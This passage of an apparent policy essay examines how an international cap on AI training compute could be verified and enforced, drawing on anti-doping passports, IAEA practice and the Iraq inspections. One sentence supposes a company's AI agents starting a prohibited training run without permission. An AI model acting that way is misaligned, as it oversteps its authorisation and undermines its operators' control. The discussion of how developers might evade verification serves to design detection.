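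The passport is worse at detecting small doses. *mRNA Biomarkers in Dried Blood Spots May Improve Detection* (Andersen, Oliveira and colleagues, 2025) cites two studies of transfusions. The review *Altitude and Erythropoietin* describes a study in which ten athletes took low doses of EPO twice a week for eight weeks.

| Doping method | Share detected |
|---|---|
| Transfusion of about 130 ml of packed red cells | 29% by software, within six days |
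| Transfusions of 450–1,350 ml of blood | 20% by software, 80% with a blinded expert over a season |
| Low doses of EPO | None of ten athletes |

The last result may be too pessimistic, because the researchers took no samples after the EPO course ended, when the number of new cells falls. The jump from 20% to 80% suggests an expert can recognise a pattern over a season even when few individual readings look abnormal.

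*Future opportunities for the Athlete Biological Passport* reports that the passport had led to findings of more than 180 doping violations by 2022, about 14 a year, and credits it with deterring heavier doping. Sports bodies also use the passport to choose whom to test for drugs, as *Ten years of collecting hematological athlete biological passport samples* describes.

### A passport for a data centre

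A verifier could record a data centre's power use, network traffic and output. The raw figures would be of little use because they rise and fall with demand. Ratios should be steadier, such as the electricity the site uses, or the data its machines exchange, per token of output.

Suppose electricity per token at a site with 10,000 H100s normally varies by 2% from day to day (one standard deviation). If the developer secretly moves 5% of the chips to training, the site produces fewer tokens with the same power, so electricity per token rises by 5.3%. That is just outside the range that covers 99% of normal days, so about half the days would look abnormal. At the rate used earlier, those 500 chips would need 46 days to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the verifier would have plenty of time to notice. If the developer moves only 1% of the chips, about 2% of days would look abnormal, compared with 1% at an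 honest site, and the verifier would probably not notice. At a site with 100,000 chips, 1% is 1,000 chips, which could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in 23 days.

The reported token count must also be accurate. A developer that reported 5% more answers than it had produced would make the ratio look normal, so the verifier would still need to replay a sample of the answers.

Anti-doping scientists can compare an athlete with thousands of others, but there are few large AI data centres, and their owners keep changing the chips and software. A software update that let a model answer with 20% less computing would hide the signal of forbidden work. The verifier would need a log of such changes, much as the passport software allows for age, sex, sport and altitude, and would have to start a new baseline after each major one. A developer could then schedule forbidden work for just after an upgrade, so the verifier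 should inspect most closely at those times.

The baseline also has to come from a period when the site was known to be compliant. If training was already under way when the record began, the software would treat that training as normal. A developer could also add hidden work gradually. Heuberger and colleagues warn that when blood samples in doping tests are only two weeks apart, the normal range can shift along with the doped values. Power meters make this problem worse because they take readings every second. The verifier should therefore compare each week with a fixed period as well as with the weeks just before it.

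Blind review would also be harder, because an expert could probably recognise a 100,000-chip site from its power use alone, even with the owner's name removed.

### Layers that fail together

Suppose that three checks on a site miss 30%, 50% and 60% of violations. If their failures are independent, a violation escapes all three with probability

0.3 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 9%.

Now suppose there is also a 20% chance that one weakness disables all three. The developer might have corrupted the cluster that analyses their data, for example. The probability of a miss becomes

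0.2 + 0.8 × 0.09 = 27%.

Adding a fourth check that misses half of violations would lower this only to about 24% if the same weakness disables that check too. Halving the chance of the shared failure would lower this to 18%. The verifier should therefore find out what weaknesses its checks share before adding another.

The EPO trial gives a small illustration. The two experts each missed two of the 23 treated cyclists. If their errors had been independent, the chance of any overlap would have been about one in six, but they both missed one of the same cyclists. His blood values varied about as much as those of a cyclist on the placebo, so a third expert would probably have cleared him too.

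Evidence about a single site combines in a similar way. Suppose a government thinks there is a 10% chance of a violation, or odds of 1 to 9. It then learns of an abnormal power reading, missing logs and a tip, which are respectively three, four and five times as likely if the site is in violation. If the three are independent, they multiply the odds by 60 and raise the probability to 87%. But if one faulty controller could have caused both the power reading and the missing logs, the two together should count for little more than one of them. Counting only the missing logs and the tip multiplies the odds by 20 and raises the probability to 69%.

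Each layer of verification helps only against the kinds of violation it covers. Baker and colleagues distinguish four ways to cheat: making false declarations, declaring forbidden work openly and hoping nobody notices, using known machines for unrecorded work, and using hidden machines. They argue that a regime is about as strong as its weakest part, because a rational cheat will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If the verifier would catch 90% of violations by the first three routes and 40% by the fourth, the regime's overall chance of detecting cheating is about 40%.

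Baker and colleagues add two qualifications. The weakest route may be so expensive that a developer prefers a riskier one. A developer could also combine several violations, each too small to matter by itself. To guard against such combinations, they suggest a lower threshold for each part of the search. With a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, for example, the verifier would look for 5 × 10²³ FLOP at declared sites and the same amount at hidden ones.

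### Two dozen false alarms a year

More checks also mean more false alarms. If a verifier tests 200 honest sites every month and each test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it should expect

200 × 12 × 0.01 = 24 false alarms a year.

If five inspectors spend two weeks on each false alarm, the false alarms take about 240 inspector-weeks, or the full working year of five people. Suppose one of the 200 sites is in violation all year and each test has a 70% chance of catching it. The verifier would then get about eight genuine alarms, and three in four alarms would still be false.

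This depends heavily on how the verifier combines its checks. The table uses the same three checks, assuming a 1% false-alarm rate for each and independent errors.

| The verifier investigates if | Violations caught by one round of tests | False alarms a year |
|---|---|---|
| Any check gives an alarm | 91% | 71 |
| At least two do | 55% | Fewer than one |
| All three do | 14% | Almost none |

No single rule in the table is good enough. The verifier could ask a question after one alarm and inspect after two, which would preserve most of the detection while keeping the burden tolerable. False alarms can also share a cause. If all 200 sites install the same faulty software update, a year's worth of alarms could arrive in one morning.

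### What counts as proof

Anti-doping law applies strict liability to drugs found in a sample. An athlete whose urine contains a banned substance has committed a violation regardless of intent, and fault affects only the penalty. A case based on an athlete's biological passport needs more argument because nobody has found a drug. In both kinds of case, the hearing panel must reach "comfortable satisfaction", which the Sport Integrity Commission's *Article 3*, part of New Zealand's anti-doping rules, places between a balance of probability and proof beyond reasonable doubt, without giving a percentage. The panel must also consider how serious the allegation is.

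IAEA inspectors report to a board of 35 governments, which votes on whether a country has failed to comply. The board can act without proof that nuclear material has been diverted if the agency cannot verify that none has. Politics affects these votes. An exile group revealed Iran's Natanz site in 2002, but the board did not find Iran in non-compliance until September 2005, by 22 votes to one with 12 abstentions. In 2004 the board called South Korea's secret enrichment a serious concern but did not find the country in non-compliance.

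A government can issue a national compliance report without convincing any other government. In 2014 the US State Department reported that Russia had violated the treaty on intermediate-range missiles by testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it. The United States did not publicly name the missile until 2017, and the NATO allies did not jointly endorse the charge until December 2018. These steps took years partly because it was hard to share the evidence without exposing how American intelligence had collected it.

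| | Who decides | What they have to establish | Independent appeal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug in a sample | Hearing panel | The substance was there | Yes |
| Biological passport | Three experts, then a hearing panel | The athlete doped | Yes |
| IAEA | Board of 35 governments | A breach, or that the agency cannot rule out diversion | No |
| National report | One government | Whatever that government requires | No |

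Strict liability would suit a compute cap. A run above 10²⁴ FLOP breaks the cap whether the developer intended it or an engineer miscounted, though intent could still affect the penalty. Strict liability would also cover a run that a company's AI agents started without permission. A research ban needs a different test, because the same experiment may be forbidden or allowed depending on its purpose.

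For a treaty, it seems best to separate judging the evidence from choosing a response. A technical panel would say what happened and how sure it was, and governments would then decide what to do. A government that opposed the response could vote against it without having to dispute the panel's findings.

### Iraq in 2002 and 2003

The United States and Britain justified invading Iraq in March 2003 partly by claiming that Iraq had stocks of chemical and biological weapons and was rebuilding its nuclear programme. The claims were false. The Iraq Survey Group, which searched the country after the invasion, concluded in 2004 that Iraq had ended its nuclear programme and destroyed its undeclared chemical stockpile in 1991.

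Inspectors had returned to Iraq in November 2002 after nearly four years away. By the end of February 2003, UNMOVIC, the UN body that inspected for chemical and biological weapons and missiles, had carried out more than 550 inspections at about 350 sites, according to its report as republished by Scoop. It gave no notice, was let in promptly almost every time and saw no convincing evidence that Iraq knew in advance where inspectors were going.

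The IAEA handled the nuclear question. In January its head, Mohamed ElBaradei, said that with sustained Iraqi cooperation the agency could give "credible assurance" within a few months that Iraq had no nuclear weapons programme, as UN News' *IAEA chief* (2003) reported. On 7 March he told the Security Council that three months of inspections had found no evidence or plausible indication of a revived programme, and no sign that Iraq had tried to import uranium since 1990, according to the United Nations record. He also said that documents describing a uranium purchase from Niger were not authentic, and that aluminium tubes Iraq had tried to buy were probably not meant for centrifuges. The nuclear finding had not changed when the inspectors left on 17 March, three days before the war began.

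The inspectors' evidence supported a fairly strong conclusion about nuclear weapons and a much weaker one about chemical and biological weapons. Enriching uranium takes large equipment and leaves particles behind, while a few lorries could carry a chemical stockpile. Suppose a government had thought each accusation 80% likely to be true before the inspections, and the inspectors had an 80% chance of finding a nuclear programme if one existed but only a 20% chance of finding hidden chemical weapons. If they found neither, the probability of a nuclear programme would fall to 44%, but the probability of chemical weapons would fall only to 76%.

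Hans Blix, who led UNMOVIC, told the Council that Iraq had still not accounted for large quantities of chemical agent, but that this did not mean the agent existed. He also called the conditions for interviewing Iraqi scientists without undue influence "difficult to attain inside Iraq" (PBS, 2003). On 7 March he asked for months, not years, to finish the work.

Many accusers treated missing paperwork as a sign of hidden weapons and failed searches as a sign of good hiding. If a search finds nothing, the probability of a violation must fall, unless the search had no chance of finding one. Several governments agreed on the accusation, but they shared sources, so their agreement was not the independent confirmation it appeared to be. Much of the accusation about biological weapons came from the defector mentioned earlier, whose claims reached Washington through German intelligence.

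The inspectors did find one clear violation. Iraq's Al Samoud 2 missile could fly further than the permitted 150 km. Blix ordered Iraq to destroy the missiles, and it began doing so under supervision on 1 March. Inspections had produced a proportionate remedy within weeks, but by then the US government was focused on a different question.

### From a question to a shutdown

How sure a government should be before it acts depends on what it plans to do. If acting against a real violation brings a benefit *B*, and acting against an innocent party does harm *C*, acting is worthwhile when the probability of a violation exceeds

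*C*/(*B* + *C*).

Asking an innocent developer a question does little harm, so a small suspicion is enough to justify asking. The table applies the formula to four responses, using invented values for the ratio of harm to benefit.

| Response | *C*/*B* | Act when a violation is at least this likely |
|---|---|---|
| Request for clarification | 1/49 | 2% |
| Focused inspection | 1/9 | 10% |
| Temporary shutdown | 1/2 | 33% |
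| Penalty | 4 | 80% |

Baker and colleagues propose a similar sequence for ambiguous findings and recommend a standing commission of experts to handle the first questions. The United States and the Soviet Union had such a commission from 1972. In 1973 American analysts saw new silos at Soviet missile fields. If the silos were for missiles, they would have broken the limit on launchers. Soviet officials told the commission that the silos were hardened launch-control posts, and the United States dropped the matter in 1977 after further talks and a review of its intelligence.

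In a focused inspection, the verifier would temporarily take more samples and interview more staff at the suspect site. Nuclear inspectors often measure a plant's whole inventory again when they find an ambiguity. This takes up the operator's time, which gives it a reason to keep good records. If the inspection doesn't settle the matter, the verifier could get more detailed results than a yes or no from its automated tests, or let the developer's own staff check the declarations. The verifier's staff would read the code only as a last resort, because that would expose the developer's secrets.

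A temporary shutdown stops work at the declared site while the investigation continues, but it doesn't stop work at a hidden one. At $2.50 per chip-hour, closing a site with 10,000 chips costs about $4.2 million a week. If the verifier shut a site of that size for a week after each of the 24 false alarms, honest owners would lose about $100 million a year. The agreement could require the verifier's funders to compensate owners when the verifier finds nothing, which would discourage careless shutdowns and make owners less likely to resist.

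The sequence also has to fit the time available. With 1,000 H100s, reaching the cap would take 23 days, so the verifier could allow two days for an answer and five for an inspection before demanding a shutdown. With 10,000, it would take only 2.3 days, so the verifier might have to stop the work before asking questions, even though a shutdown requires stronger evidence than a question. It could limit the disruption by stopping only the suspicious job.

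Baker and colleagues also consider partial penalties for unproven violations. Without them, if the government had to be 80% sure before imposing a penalty, a developer could commit ten small violations, each leaving the government 60% sure, and never be penalized. But partial penalties may punish an innocent developer. Stricter inspection for a year would remove much of the incentive to commit such violations and do less harm to an honest developer.

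Some verification devices could also shut chips down remotely. Baker and colleagues recommend requiring several parties to approve any shutdown, since otherwise one government could switch off a rival's data centres.

### Who is responsible

Suppose inspectors find an illegal training run in a commercial data centre. The developer rented the machines, a cloud company owns them and a government regulates both. Each may say it didn't know about the run.

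Baker and colleagues suggest using reporting duties to find out who was involved in a suspicious run. A cloud company can normally see more of what happens on its machines than an international verifier can, and a government can see more of what happens on its territory. If the company promptly reports the run, the developer is the main suspect. If the company doesn't report a run it should have noticed, it may be complicit, and the same reasoning applies to the government.

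An honest cloud company can still miss a prohibited training run, particularly if it has promised not to look at its customers' data. A developer could also divide the work among several companies so that none of them handles an illegal amount of computing. The agreement would have to specify what each company must check, such as a customer's identity and the total computing that customer has rented, so that an investigator can tell whether the company did its duty.

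A government could also report a violation to protect itself. It might order a secret training run, then blame the developer once inspectors got close. The timing of the report would help to expose this, as would records of who paid for the chips and who received the finished weights. Until it is clear who ordered the run, other governments could hold the state responsible for stopping it and preserving the evidence, without accusing the state of ordering it. If the state did neither, that accusation would be much more plausible.

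### When a party refuses access

Refusing an inspection can prevent the verifier from ever finding direct evidence. Baker and colleagues note that a verifier could respond to a refusal by presuming a violation, as happens in nuclear non-proliferation, or the agreement could make the refusal itself a violation.

A refusal to be inspected is stronger evidence of a violation when compliant developers rarely refuse. Suppose a developer has a 10% chance of being in violation, and that 90% of violators and 30% of compliant developers would refuse a very intrusive inspection. A refusal then raises the probability of a violation to only 25%. If a less intrusive inspection cut refusals by compliant developers to 3%, and violators still refused 90% of the time, a refusal would raise it to 77%. Iraq's obstruction of inspectors in the late 1990s seems to have been a refusal by a party with no active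 programme to hide. Verifiers can give compliant developers fewer reasons to refuse by inspecting through sealed equipment that outputs only an agreed answer.

Under anti-doping rules, officials do not have to guess why an athlete missed a test. Top athletes must say where they will be for one hour each day. A total of three missed tests or failures to give this information in a 12-month period is a violation, even without proof that the athlete took a banned substance. The *2027 International Standard for Results Management* requires the anti-doping organisation to prove that the tester made a reasonable attempt to find the athlete, and a second missed test counts only if the athlete had already been told of the first. The rules then presume negligence, which the athlete can try to disprove.

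An AI agreement could count repeated blocked inspections or missing logs as a violation, but waiting for the third would be too lenient. With 10,000 chips, a developer could complete a forbidden run while blocking each of the first two inspections, without breaking the access rule. The number of failures allowed should therefore depend on the size of the site. A small cluster might get two warnings, while a large one would have to power down until inspectors got in.

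### When the prohibited model exists

Inspectors could watch Iraq destroy its missiles and count them. But a developer told to delete a model may keep a copy, and wiping the memory of every declared machine would not erase a copy stored on a disk in a safe.

American regulators have already ordered companies to delete models. In 2021 the Federal Trade Commission required the photo company Everalbum to destroy face-recognition models built from users' pictures without proper consent, and to confirm in a sworn statement that it had done so. Requiring a sworn statement works reasonably well for a company that wants to stay in business and whose managers could go to prison for lying, but a state has less to fear from making a false one.

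Limiting the chips available to run the model would only partly help. The weights of the leading open models take up about one terabyte, as noted earlier, and would fit in the memory of 13 H100s. MIRI's draft treaty allows 16 H100s outside monitored sites, so a violator could run a model of that size without breaking the chip limit. The violator could not serve millions of users or run thousands of copies. That may matter if the danger comes from automated research, but not if a single answer could help someone build a weapon.

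The other parties could also try to reduce the violator's advantage. Suppose the illegal model took three times the permitted compute. If algorithms improve threefold a year and the cap stays fixed, compliant developers would catch up in about a year. Barring the violator from all frontier training for that year would prevent it from extending its lead, though it could keep using the model. But if the cap falls as algorithms improve, as it would have to in order to meet its goal, compliant developers would not catch up.

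Baker and colleagues list ways a state could respond to another state's violation, including sanctions, export controls, withdrawing security guarantees, cyber attacks and military strikes. It could also break the agreement too. The threat of any of these responses might deter a violation, but none of them removes a model that has already been built, and breaking the agreement in return could leave both governments with models they had agreed were too dangerous to build.

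A more useful demand is for the violator to hand over the training record and let the other parties test the model under joint locks. Those parties would learn what the model can do, and could start fixing the software flaws it can exploit or tightening controls on the materials it can help someone misuse. A violator might agree to this in return for lighter sanctions. The agreement should set out those terms in advance, because a developer that expects the full penalty whether or not it cooperates has no reason to admit the model exists.
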